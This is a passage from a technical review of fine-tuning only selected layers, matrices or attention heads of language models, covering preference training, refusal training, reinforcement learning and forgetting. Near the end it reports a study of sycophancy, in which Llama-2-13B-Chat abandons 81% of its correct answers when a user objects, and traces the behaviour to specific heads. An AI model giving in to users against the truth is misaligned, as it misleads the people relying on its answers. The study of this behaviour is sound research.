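Freezing a random quarter preserved no more knowledge than training everything, as the local model predicts, while freezing the lowest-ranked quarter did better on both knowledge and conversation. This comparison is the best evidence for the ranking. The lowest-ranked quarter's lead of about 1.5 points on MMLU is much larger than the 0.25-point difference between the two random draws. But two draws on one model give little evidence of how much random choices vary, and this model and method also had the largest MMLU gain of the 20 comparisons.

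Shi and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B using the ranking from Llama 2 7B, which overlaps only modestly with Mistral's own. This serves as a second, unintended control. When they trained the top 75% of matrices, the Llama ranking gave 62.10 on MMLU and 4.72 on MT-Bench, while Mistral's own ranking gave 62.14 and 4.87. Using Mistral's own ranking may have improved conversation slightly, but it made almost no difference to retained knowledge.

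Pan and colleagues noticed that in models trained with LoRA, the weights in the input and output tables were often hundreds of times larger in norm than those in the layers between. Their method, LISA (layerwise importance sampling), trains both tables throughout, along with a few whole layers redrawn at random at regular intervals. Despite the method's name, every layer between the tables has the same chance of selection, and as *ScaleOT* (2024) points out, LISA doesn't estimate the importance of individual layers.

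With Llama 2 7B trained on Alpaca-GPT4, LISA, which trains two random layers at a time, scored 46.21 on MMLU and 4.94 on MT-Bench, compared with 45.66 and 4.75 for full fine-tuning. These gains of 0.55 and 0.19 are larger than the 0.32 and 0.13 that ILA added to full fine-tuning with the same model and dataset. The studies use different training settings, so this doesn't show that LISA is better than ILA, but gains of this size evidently don't require an importance ranking.

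Redrawing the layers during training seems to help. When Pan and colleagues kept the same random layers for the whole run, MT-Bench scores fell to between 4.60 and 4.67, below full fine-tuning. With ten draws of two layers, about 15 of the 32 layers would be trained at some point, so LISA is more like a different training schedule than like freezing most of the model.

Pan and colleagues also tested Llama 2 70B, which is much larger than most models in this literature. Full fine-tuning lowered its MT-Bench writing score from 7.77 to 6.45, while LISA raised it to 8.18, but the writing category has only about ten questions. When they trained the same model on grade-school mathematics, it scored 61.1 with LISA and 67.1 with full fine-tuning, so restricting training can also limit what a model learns.

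*Layer-wise Importance Matters* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced importance-aware sparse tuning (IST), which trains LoRA in a quarter of the layers at each step. It selects layers with high learned importance scores more often, instead of sampling all layers uniformly. After every ten steps, IST picks several random sets, each containing half the layers, and measures the loss for each set with the LoRA updates outside it reduced to a quarter of their strength. If one set gives a lower loss than the others, the scores of its layers rise.

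They compared this with random selection while training LLaMA 7B on commonsense questions:

| Layers trained at each step | Random | Ranked by IST |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 32 | 67.1 | 73.7 |
| 8 of 32 | 75.8 | 76.5 |

Training all 32 layers scored 74.7. Choosing layers by rank instead of at random raised the score by 6.6 points when four layers were trained, but by only 0.7 when eight were. With eight layers, even random selection scored higher than training all 32. Ranking probably matters most when very few weights are trained, because a random choice is then more likely to leave out something the task needs. Layer importance also differed by task, with layers 2 and 32 important for commonsense questions but less so for arithmetic.

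Results also depend on when the layers are ranked. *GRASS* (Tian, Tang and colleagues, 2026) chooses layers at random, with probabilities based on the average size of their gradients. It compares fixing these probabilities after a 150-step trial with continuing to update them. The table shows average scores on six arithmetic tests, alongside the paper's results for LISA.

| Model | Uniform (LISA) | Fixed after the trial | Updated during training |
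|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 33.63 | 30.69 | 34.22 |
| Gemma 2B | 56.46 | 59.00 | 60.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.57 | 56.59 | 59.59 |

The fixed ranking beat uniform sampling in one model, lost to it in another and tied with it in the third, while the updated ranking beat it in all three. This is consistent with ILA's finding that its rankings after 1% of training overlap only weakly with its later ones. ILA avoids the problem by ranking the matrices after much more training, which takes more compute. *DLP* (2025) also reports that sampling layers by an importance score beats LISA by 4.88% in average accuracy on commonsense questions.

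These comparisons all measure how well a model learns a new task. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting instead. They ranked layers by importance in two ways, first by how much the loss rises when the model skips a layer, and then by how much LoRA changes it. The two rankings were negatively correlated in every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion weights. The models depended most on their early layers, but training changed the late layers most.

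They then trained several models on two tasks in sequence, updating the same six layers for both. Training the six layers that LoRA changes most made models forget more of the first task than training the six it changes least. In Llama-3.2-3B, training the least-changed layers also led to less forgetting than elastic weight consolidation applied to all layers. Part of the difference may be because layers that change little also learn less of the second task. The experiment also measures forgetting of a recently learned task, not of knowledge from pre-training. It is still relevant to alignment, because training the same highly ranked layers for SFT and then DPO could make DPO overwrite more of what the model learned from SFT.

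## Training only the lower, middle or upper layers

The simplest way to choose layers is by depth, which needs no trial run or ranking like ILA's. Experimental results conflict on which depth is best. In one pair of papers, preference training worked well when it changed only the layer nearest the input and almost failed when it changed only the layer nearest the output. A later study with better controls supports training the middle layers, as do studies of safety training and reinforcement learning. The first two papers never tested the middle layers, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

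One measure makes the results easier to compare. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, call it layer contribution, the share of the full improvement that remains when training changes only one layer:

contribution = (restricted score − starting score) / (full score − starting score)

The same formula works for a group of layers. It covers only what the model gains, not what it forgets.

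### DPO at the two ends of the model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, tested training only the first or last layers of Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B. They first ran SFT on each base model with 200,000 dialogues. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of answer pairs compared by AI, training every weight in one or three layers at either the start or the end of the model and freezing the rest.

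The table shows the 8B model's results on two tests in which another model judges the answers. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model's answers beat those of a reference model, after correcting for answer length. Arena-Hard measures a similar win rate on harder prompts. The contributions are calculated from the scores.

| Layers trained with DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Contribution | Arena-Hard | Contribution |
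|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 0% | 3.6 | 0% |
| First | 14.94 | 69% | 24.8 | 94% |
| First three | 16.38 | 78% | 25.3 | 96% |
| Last | 4.03 | 6% | 8.2 | 20% |
| Last three | 4.05 | 6% | 10.4 | 30% |
| All | 20.16 | 100% | 26.2 | 100% |

The first layer has about 218 million weights, less than 3% of the model, yet training it alone gave most of the benefit of training everything. The result was the same for the 3B model. Training only the first layer raised its AlpacaEval score from 2.83 to 9.49, compared with 3.52 for training only the last layer and 11.44 for training all layers.

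Training only the last layer also made the model worse. Before DPO, the 8B model scored 6.99 on the first turn of MT-Bench conversations and 6.43 on the second. After DPO on only its last layer, it scored 5.67, lower than either. If the layer had just failed to learn preferences, the score would have stayed the same, so the training settings may have been too aggressive for that layer.

The learning rates weaken this comparison. The experiments on individual layers all used a rate of 0.000005, while the full run used the best rate from a search, which was ten times lower. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, a 2025 follow-up by the same group (Zhu, Xie and colleagues), reports the same 8B results again rather than replicating them, but it also tests different learning rates on Qwen2.5-7B. Raising the rate tenfold cut the AlpacaEval score from 25.20 to 12.05 when the whole model was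 trained. With the same β, the higher rate improved the score from 17.53 to 20.66 when only a single added layer was trained. A comparison of layers at one learning rate therefore partly measures which layers that rate suits. Nobody has run a search for the individual layers, though the gap between Llama's first and last layers is large enough that it may well remain after one.

The model's structure may also help explain the gap. Every later layer processes the output of the first layer, so changing the first layer can alter the whole computation even though the later weights are frozen. The last layer's output passes through only the final normalization and the output table.

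### A new layer before the first

Zhu, Zhang and Wang used this result to design a method that keeps all the original weights unchanged. They copy the first layer, place the copy in front of the original and train only the copy. Before training, they set the copy's attention output matrix and feed-forward down matrix to zero, so the new layer adds nothing to its input and the model behaves exactly as it did without it.

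Because the original layers are intact, the program can run each prompt both with and without the new layer. It then mixes the two sets of token scores:

final scores = λ × (scores with the new layer) + (1 − λ) × (scores without it)

Setting λ to 0 gives the original model, setting it to 1 gives the aligned one, and values above 1 exaggerate the difference. Running both paths roughly doubles the memory needed to store attention keys and values.

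At λ = 1, the added layer matched full DPO on AlpacaEval, scoring 20.45 against 20.16 for Llama 3.1-8B and 25.74 against 25.20 for Qwen2.5-7B. It scored slightly lower than full DPO on Arena-Hard for both models. Training the added layer on Qwen took 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours 35 minutes for the full model. Zhu and colleagues also tried LoRA on Qwen, which took 1 hour 50 minutes and scored 22.04 at rank 8 and 24.97 at rank 128.

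Adding two or three layers worked worse than adding one. With Llama 3.1-8B at a fixed setting, the scores were 17.66 for one added layer, 14.27 for two and 14.78 for three. Adding more trainable layers near the input therefore doesn't by itself increase the benefit, although larger additions might need different settings.

### Sliding a window through the layers

The most careful study of depth in preference training is *Hierarchical Alignment* (Chen, Dong and Zhang, 2025), which ran DPO on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each run applied LoRA to one block of neighbouring layers, covering nine of Qwen's 28 layers or eleven of Llama's 32. The study trained eight overlapping blocks per model, with three random seeds for each. The adapters had rank 16 and changed only the attention matrices. Every run used the same 10,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, with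 a learning rate of 0.00001 and β = 0.1.

They measured the DPO loss on 300 prompts that the models had not trained on. An untrained model has m = 0 in the DPO formula, so its loss is

−log σ(0) = ln 2 ≈ 0.6931

The table shows how far each block lowered the loss below that level, as a share of the reduction from training adapters in all layers. Layers are numbered from 0 at the input.

| Qwen layers | Loss | Contribution | Llama layers | Loss | Contribution |
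|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.6919 | 7% | 0–10 | 0.6699 | 60% |
| 3–11 | 0.6894 | 20% | 3–13 | 0.6584 | 90% |
| 6–14 | 0.6846 | 45% | 6–16 | 0.6559 | 97% |
| 9–17 | 0.6799 | 70% | 9–19 | 0.6582 | 91% |
| 10–18 | 0.6769 | 85% | 11–21 | 0.6627 | 79% |
| 13–21 | 0.6753 | 94% | 14–24 | 0.6725 | 53% |
| 16–24 | 0.6811 | 64% | 17–27 | 0.6822 | 28% |
| 19–27 | 0.6854 | 41% | 21–31 | 0.6817 | 30% |
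| All | 0.6742 | 100% | All | 0.6546 | 100% |

Both models learned fastest when the block was near the middle, with its centre about 60% of the way through Qwen and a little over a third of the way through Llama. The procedure for choosing a representative block also favours the middle, because it takes the block nearest the centre from among several whose losses were too close to separate with three seeds. This gave layers 10–18 for Qwen and 9–19 for Llama, neither of which had the lowest average loss.

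None of these runs learned much. Training only Qwen's first block hardly changed the loss. Even with adapters in every layer, the typical value of σ(βm) rose only from 0.50 to 0.51 for Qwen and 0.52 for Llama. Training lasted about 625 steps, so the blocks may differ mainly in how quickly they learn. Longer training or a higher learning rate could narrow the differences or change the order.

A block of nine layers also has fewer trained parameters than adapters in all 28 layers. To separate the effect of location from that of parameter count, Chen and colleagues trained a control with adapters of rank 5 or 6 in every layer and exactly as many parameters in total as the middle block. The middle block had a lower loss than the control on both models, by 0.0086 on Qwen (95% interval 0.0078 to 0.0095) and 0.0057 on Llama (0.0006 to 0.0109).

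This control reduced the loss by 0.0076 on Qwen and 0.0248 on Llama, close to the averages for the lower, middle and upper blocks (0.0084 and 0.0217). The middle block's advantage at equal size therefore seems to come from each adapter achieving more there in a short run. A higher learning rate for the control might have closed the gap, but the study used one rate throughout.

### Whether the answers were better

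Chen and colleagues then had the models write answers to new prompts. DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-5.5 compared pairs of answers in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. The three authors also judged answers to 120 prompts per model without knowing which model had written which answer. They read Chinese translations, so their votes partly reflect the translation.

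The table gives the block's net preference, which is its wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. "Spread out" means the control of equal size. An asterisk marks results whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Comparison | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GPT-5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, 10–18 or all layers | −0.043 | −0.029 | −0.089 |
| Llama 8B, 9–19 or all layers | −0.061* | −0.077* | −0.069 |
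| Qwen 7B, 10–18 or spread out | +0.081* | +0.049 | not tested |
| Llama 8B, 11–21 or spread out | −0.076* | −0.083* | not tested |
| Qwen 14B, 16–31 or all layers | +0.018 | +0.042 | not tested |

For the two main models, every judge leaned toward training all layers, although only the two results for Llama were clear. More surprisingly, both judges preferred Llama's answers with the equal-sized control, which had spread-out adapters, even though the middle block had a lower DPO loss. The loss seems to be a poor guide to answer quality when the differences are this small, and the conclusion about the middle layers is based mainly on the loss.

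Training only the middle layers compares better at other model sizes. A third judge, Qwen3-Max, scored answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen2.5-14B, DPO raised the score by 0.429 in the middle layers and by 0.428 in all layers, while the spread-out adapters raised it by 0.335. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gain was 0.201 with the middle layers and 0.206 with all layers. These scores all come from one training seed, so the intervals don't include the variation between runs.

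Another experiment took the models trained with adapters in all layers and switched off some of the adapters. Keeping only the middle third preserved 77% of the loss reduction on Qwen and 65% on Llama, more than keeping either of the other thirds. But when Qwen3-Max scored Llama's answers, removing the lowest third's adapters lowered the average score the most, by 0.455, while removing the middle third's made no clear difference. Adapters trained together can depend on one another, so neither result shows what one third of the layers could learn alone.

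Training only the middle block takes less memory and time than training all the layers, because the gradient doesn't have to pass below the lowest layer that has adapters. This advantage doesn't depend on the judges. On Qwen2.5-7B, training the middle block used 60 gigabytes of memory and took 1.3 seconds per step, compared with 77 gigabytes and 1.6 seconds for each of the two all-layer versions.

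### Refusal training for reasoning models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used SFT to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests. These models had already learned to solve problems by writing long chains of reasoning. In the training data, each request comes with a one-line thought that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. Full fine-tuning on such data makes models safer but worse at reasoning.

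One study compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models of 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. It tested safety with the 310 requests in StrongREJECT and a second set of harmful questions, and reasoning with competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and two programming tests. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The 14B model got slightly worse at programming and the 8B model at mathematics, while the 7B model improved slightly.

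They then looked for the smallest change that would still work in the 14B model, which has 48 layers. Rank 1 was enough. Within the feed-forward part, adapting only the up matrix worked about as well as adapting all three matrices and better on programming, while the down matrix alone was noticeably worse. With rank-1 adapters on the up matrices of just 16 layers, the results were:

| Layers adapted | Trade-off between safety and reasoning |
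|---|---|
| 5–20 | Noticeably worse than all layers |
| 17–32 | Equal to all layers on mathematics and science, slightly behind on programming |
| 25–40 | Noticeably worse than all layers |

The study plots these trade-offs with one point per training epoch, and the best points form a frontier. This measures safety and retained reasoning together, which the preference studies above mostly don't. The comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning has two weaknesses. LoRA ran for ten epochs and full fine-tuning for five, so LoRA had twice as many chances to produce a good point. Both also used a learning rate of 0.00005, which is 25 times the rate that Zhu, Zhang and Wang used for SFT of all weights. A lower rate might have preserved more reasoning in the full runs. The comparison between depths doesn't have these problems, since all three groups used the same method and the same number of adapters.

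Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory of why LoRA forgets less. They replace the language model with a linear map and assume that the old skill and the new task use separate input directions. In the new training data, the old directions contain only faint noise. Full training eventually learns to ignore that noise by shrinking the old weights to zero, which erases the old skill. A LoRA update has too low a rank to erase everything. If the new task needs rank k and LoRA has rank r ≥ k, then, apart from terms that vanish when the noise is small,

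old-task loss ≤ C (r − k) / D

C is the loss from forgetting the old skill completely, and D measures how many directions that skill is spread over. With r = 16, k = 1 and D = 100, LoRA can cause at most 15% of the maximum damage.

The result for full training depends heavily on the assumption that training runs until it converges. Let s be the size of the new task's signal and n the size of the noise. Under gradient descent with small steps η, after t steps the remaining error on the new task is proportional to exp(−2ηs²t), while the old weights have shrunk by a factor of exp(−2ηn²t). If the signal is ten times the noise, the old weights have lost less than 5% of their size by the time the error on the new task falls to 1% of its starting value. In this model, stopping full training early would also protect the old skill.

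The theory predicts that LoRA should work less well when the old skill is simpler, with a smaller D. One result fits this prediction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests and tested it on ordinary language tasks, and LoRA gave no good trade-off. But they assumed that these tasks have a smaller D and didn't measure it. The model was also much smaller than the reasoning models, so its size may also explain the result. The theory has only one matrix, so it can't explain why the middle layers worked best.

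### Reinforcement learning in one layer

Reinforcement learning also seems to work best on the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues trained one layer at a time in seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, using three algorithms related to GRPO. The tasks were mathematics, programming and making decisions as an agent. Training a single layer often produced most of the improvement gained from training every weight, and sometimes more. The best layers were mostly in the middle, and those near the input and output contributed much less.

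Zhang and colleagues found that the rankings of layers correlated strongly across datasets, tasks, algorithms and the two model families. Luck can partly explain why the best of many layers scores well, but it wouldn't make the rankings agree. This agreement makes it more plausible that middle layers play a general role, at least when Qwen models learn new skills. Reinforcement learning that trains every layer changes nearly all of them by a similar amount, so the weight changes alone wouldn't have revealed this pattern.

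A study of robots shows that the middle layers aren't always the best ones to train. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, worked with π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into movements. It has 18 layers for language and vision and 18 for choosing actions. On five simulated tasks, training one late action layer, about 1% of the weights, did as well as training all 36 layers. On a real robot, both versions succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts at each of three tasks. The system also trains small auxiliary networks to correct the model's actions, but the model improved on its own as well.

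Several layers worked about equally well. On one simulated task, the success rate ranged from 88% to 95% depending on which action layer was trained, and from 49% to 93% depending on which language layer was trained. Jia and colleagues also found that training one action layer changed what later, frozen layers attended to. This helps explain how training one layer can be enough, but it is also a reason to doubt that frozen layers will preserve old skills.

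### What could reconcile the results

On Llama 3.1-8B, the two preference studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Zhu, Zhang and Wang found that the first layers were much better to train than the last. Chen and colleagues found the same order: the first eleven layers contributed 60% and the last eleven 30%. They also tested the layers in between, which did better than either. The experiments on refusal training skipped the first few layers and the last several, so they don't show whether training the very first layer would have worked.

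The results for Qwen2.5-7B are harder to reconcile. One new layer before the first matched full DPO on AlpacaEval, but LoRA in the first nine layers had a contribution of only 7%. The experiments differ in at least four ways:

- The new layer had 222 million trained weights, including a feed-forward part. The LoRA block had 3.2 million and changed only attention.
- The value of β was 0.005 in one study and 0.1 in the other. With β = 0.1, an added layer in Llama 3.1-8B scored only 7.08 on AlpacaEval, compared with 17.66 at 0.01.
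- The new layer went into a model that had just had SFT on dialogues, and the preference data came from a different source.
- One result is a win rate for complete answers and the other is a DPO loss.

Any of these could matter, and no experiment has changed just one of them. The value of β and the choice of which matrices to train seem the most likely causes. If most of the effect comes from training the feed-forward part of the first layer, adapters on attention alone would leave that part unchanged.

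The evidence for training the middle layers comes from more varied experiments than the evidence for training the first layer, including DPO, refusal training and reinforcement learning. SFT experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Harada and colleagues also favoured the middle layers. In reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues trained whole layers one at a time and found that the middle layers worked better than those near the input, but they taught new skills rather than preferences. The DPO and refusal experiments that favour the middle used LoRA, so they don't show how the middle compares with the first layer in preference training when every weight in the chosen layers can change. For Llama models, the first few layers are still a reasonable choice for preference training. The last few layers did poorly in every language-model experiment here that tested them.

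### The cost to other skills

Zhu, Zhang and Wang also tested how their added layer affected other skills. The last row gives the score for the second turn of MT-Bench conversations.

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B, before | Llama 3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.78 | 59.91 | 71.39 | 70.37 |
| CMMLU (Chinese knowledge) | 47.56 | 47.86 | 81.84 | 81.28 |
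| GSM8K (mathematics) | 57.01 | 60.65 | 82.22 | 72.71 |
| Second turn | 6.43 | 7.13 | 7.01 | 6.70 |

Llama's scores did not drop, but Qwen's score on grade-school mathematics fell by 9.5 points even though all of its original weights were frozen. The paper gives no scores for full DPO on the first three tests, so we can't tell whether freezing made the drop smaller or larger.

Only the second-turn scores allow that comparison, and on those, full training did better than freezing. Full DPO raised Qwen's score from 7.01 to 7.80, while the added layer lowered it to 6.70. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the preference data, which contains only single-turn conversations, but full DPO improved the score with the same data. In another run, an extra epoch of SFT on multi-turn dialogues prevented the drop, so starting from a better model can apparently avoid it.

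Reducing λ restores the old skills but also shrinks the gain from alignment. At λ = 0.5, Qwen kept 43% of its gain on AlpacaEval and still had 47% of its loss on mathematics. Adjusting λ lets a user choose how much alignment to apply, but it doesn't improve the trade-off between the two.

*Hierarchical Alignment* has no comparable test of general knowledge, but it reports how far training moved the models' output probabilities on the preferred answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a similar measure predicts forgetting. The table compares blocks with almost the same reduction in loss.

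| Model and layers | Contribution | Change in outputs (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3–13 | 90% | 0.047 |
| Llama, 9–19 | 91% | 0.030 |
| Llama, 6–16 | 97% | 0.040 |
| Llama, all | 100% | 0.060 |
| Qwen, 13–21 | 94% | 0.004 |
| Qwen, all | 100% | 0.009 |

Training layers 9–19 of Llama changed its outputs about a third less than training layers 3–13, although the two blocks made nearly equal contributions. In each model, training the best block also changed the outputs less than training all layers did. A slightly weaker full run wouldn't remove that difference. For small updates, the divergence grows with the square of the update, so reducing Qwen's full run to 94% of its effect would lower the divergence only from 0.009 to about 0.008.

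This is the best sign that choosing layers by depth could reduce forgetting at equal alignment. It also fits earlier findings that RLHF changed the lowest layers more than was useful (Lin and colleagues) and that models depend most on their early layers (Abbes and colleagues). But the link to forgetting is indirect because Shenfeld and colleagues studied new skills rather than preferences. The DPO loss also may not measure very well whether alignment is equal.

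An exploratory run on a different preference dataset shows that retention can be misleading by itself. Qwen3-Max scored Qwen2.5-7B's answers at 3.07 before training, 2.90 after DPO in all layers, 2.88 after DPO in the middle third and 3.05 after DPO in the upper third. The upper-third run preserved the old behaviour best because it learned almost nothing, with a training loss of 0.6929, almost exactly that of an untrained model.

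## Training only attention, only feed-forward weights, or a few attention heads

Researchers can also choose which weights to train by their function instead of their depth. Training only attention leaves the feed-forward weights frozen, and many researchers think those weights store most of a model's factual knowledge. In the most detailed test of this idea, attention-only training protected old facts, mainly because the model learned almost no new ones. Other methods train only a few dozen attention heads. They can change a specific behaviour, such as giving in when a user objects, but their advantage over full training may depend on the learning rate.

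### Known, unknown and held-out facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied why SFT makes models give wrong answers to questions they used to answer correctly. They used short questions about four kinds of fact, such as which country a place is in. To find out what a model already knew, they asked each question 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model was right every time and as unknown if it was never right. They discarded everything in between and made three sets:

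- 8,000 known facts for training. Accuracy on these shows whether the model has learned to answer in the right format.
- 8,000 unknown facts for training. Accuracy on these shows how many new facts the model has learned.
- Held-out facts, which the model knew but did not train on. A drop in accuracy here is forgetting.

Training every weight of Qwen2.5-1.5B taught the model the format within an epoch or two, and its accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%. The model then began to memorize the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. This drop did not occur when the unknown facts were removed from the training data, so those facts caused the forgetting, not the practice at answering questions.

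They then froze different parts of the model and trained the rest on the same mixture.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query matrices | 0.006 | 0.912 | 0.901 |
| Key matrices | 0.006 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Value matrices | 0.005 | 0.920 | 0.901 |
| Output matrices | 0.006 | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| All attention | 0.010 | 0.946 | 0.931 |
| Down matrices | 0.086 | 0.956 | 0.918 |
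| Gate and up matrices | 0.242 | 0.977 | 0.883 |
| All feed-forward | 0.941 | 0.997 | 0.782 |
| Everything | 0.946 | 0.990 | 0.780 |
| Everything, no unknown facts in the data | – | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Training only the feed-forward parts caused as much forgetting as training everything. Training only attention caused very little, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that freezing weights does not in itself protect old facts, and that forgetting depends on how many new facts a model learns, whichever matrices are trained. Most of the table fits this, except the results for the query and value matrices. Models trained on only those matrices learned fewer new facts than models trained on only the down matrices, but also kept fewer old ones. They scored lowest on the known facts too, so they may just have learned the format less well.

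LoRA of rank 16 on all the matrices learned about 95% of the facts while training far fewer parameters than attention contains, so the small number of attention weights doesn't explain why training only attention learned so few. The researchers chose the learning rate using full training, so attention might have learned more at a higher rate.

Two simpler remedies did as well as freezing. Training every weight on known facts alone beat attention-only training on both remaining measures. Stopping full training at its peak would have kept about 93% of the held-out facts, as attention-only training did. Attention-only training is therefore most useful when developers can't identify the unfamiliar facts in their data or don't know when to stop training.

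The freezing results cover only this 1.5-billion-parameter model, although the other main findings also held for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. According to one of the paper's appendices, training all of attention doesn't prevent forgetting, and training a single attention matrix is the only approach that does. This contradicts the results above, in which training all of attention led to the least forgetting.

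### Attention-only training on ordinary instructions

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only in passing. A larger model judged answers to 200 AlpacaEval prompts against reference answers. The researchers tested forgetting on 229 facts that the trained model had known beforehand.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Share of gain | Held-out facts |
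|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 0% | 0.820 |
| All weights | 50.5 | 100% | 0.795 |
| Attention only | 47.2 | 72% | 0.860 |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 52.3 | 115% | 0.852 |

Attention-only training kept about 72% of the alignment gain and ended with more correct answers on old facts than the starting model. Self-distillation did better on alignment and nearly as well on facts, where the difference of 0.008 is about two questions. This method freezes nothing. It saves a copy of the model early in training and adds a penalty to the loss whenever the outputs of the model in training move away from those of the copy:

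loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL(copy's outputs ‖ model's outputs)

The 72% figure depends on when training stops. The AlpacaEval scores come from the fourth epoch, which suited the two runs that trained all the weights. After its second epoch, attention-only training scored 50.3, achieving 98% of the full gain, and its accuracy on old facts was 0.852. AlpacaEval is also noisy at this size. The untrained model's scores ranged from 37.8 to 39.8 in three evaluations.

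Attention-only training's advantage on old facts also depends on when training stops. After three epochs, the model with all weights trained scored 0.869 on held-out facts, higher than the attention-only model scored at any point. The fully trained model's accuracy then fell to 0.803 within one epoch. The paper doesn't report the AlpacaEval score after three epochs, so we can't tell how much less aligned the model would have been if training had stopped then.

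### Why new facts interfere with old ones

To find out why new facts cause forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model about invented places, varying only their names. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, partly realistic names had intermediate effects, and the model forgot more when the starting model's activations for the new names were more similar to those for real cities. If the model had simply run out of capacity, it would have forgotten in both cases.

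Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links a vector k for each subject to a vector u for its answer:

W = Σ u k^T

Here W stands for the behaviour of the whole network, not for one weight matrix. A training step of size η on a new fact, with subject vector k_new and answer vector u_new, adds

ΔW = η (u_new − ū) k_new^T

where ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. For an old subject with vector k_old, the score of any answer y then changes by

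η ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it becomes a little more likely to place Milan there too, because the two names have similar vectors. A random code overlaps little with Milan, so learning it does little damage. The account also predicts that facts the model knows less reliably are easier to lose. In ordinary training, accuracy on facts the model had known only some of the time fell from about 64% to 43%.

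On this account, freezing the feed-forward parts helps by reducing how much the model writes to this memory, but doesn't reduce the overlap between new and old facts. The benefit should therefore be largest when the training data contains many unfamiliar facts about subjects that resemble familiar ones, and small when the data teaches only a tone or a rule for refusing. Freezing is unsuitable when the model has to learn new facts. The conclusion that the memory is in the feed-forward parts comes only from the freezing experiment. The account doesn't predict it, because W covers the whole network.

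The researchers also tested penalties on weight changes, with equal numbers of known and unknown facts. An equal penalty on all weights kept 80.9% of the held-out facts. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to sensitive weights more, kept 82.6%, using Fisher information from some of the known facts to estimate sensitivity. Self-distillation, which restrains the model's outputs directly, kept 90.8%. All three methods learned more than 93% of the new facts. Protecting sensitive weights helped much less than restraining outputs, which is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that changes in outputs predict forgetting better than changes in weights.

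### Results that favour the feed-forward parts

Other experiments seem to support training the feed-forward weights instead. In the pilot study for ILA, training only the feed-forward matrices came closer to full training than training only attention did. Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught models to refuse harmful requests by adapting only the up matrices of the feed-forward layers.

Differences in what the studies measured probably explain part of this. Neither ILA's small set of general instructions nor the refusal data is likely to teach a model many new facts, so freezing the feed-forward parts probably protected little knowledge. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so a model may still pick the right answer when it can no longer recall it unaided. The refusal results show which weights can learn the new behaviour, not how much knowledge the model keeps, and the feed-forward parts may well be better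 at learning it even if training them puts more facts at risk.

The training methods and model sizes also differ. The experiments that favour feed-forward weights used LoRA on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, while Kaplan and colleagues changed the full matrices of a much smaller model. None of these studies trained each part on the same data and then measured factual recall, MMLU and refusal together, which would be needed to separate the explanations.

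### Ranking heads by path patching

Training all of attention is still coarse, because a model can have hundreds or thousands of heads. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced supervised pinpoint tuning, which finds the heads that drive one unwanted behaviour and trains only those. The paper applied it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. In its test, a model answers a question and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama-2-13B-Chat apologized almost every time and abandoned 81% of its correct answers.

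They ranked the heads by path patching, a stricter form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on a conversation in which the user objects, and save the output of every attention head.
2. Run it on the same conversation with the objection changed to agreement, and save the outputs again.
3. Repeat the first run, but give one head its output from the second. Hold all the other heads at their outputs from the first run.
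4. Measure how much the model's preference for apologizing changes.
5. Repeat this for every head.

The preference compares the model's scores for the first word of two possible replies, "Apologies" and "Yes":

F = score(Apologies) / [score(Apologies) + score(Yes)]

A head's importance is the relative change, (F_patched − F_original) / F_original. Because the other heads can't respond to the patch, this measures only the head's direct effect on the output, so a head that works by passing information to later heads would score low.

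In Llama-2-13B, about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect, and the strongest changed F by 5.1%. Replacing the outputs of the top heads with averages reduced the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%, so these heads do help to cause the behaviour in the finished model. (A later section covers methods that look for individual neurons behind sycophancy.)

### What pinpoint tuning preserved

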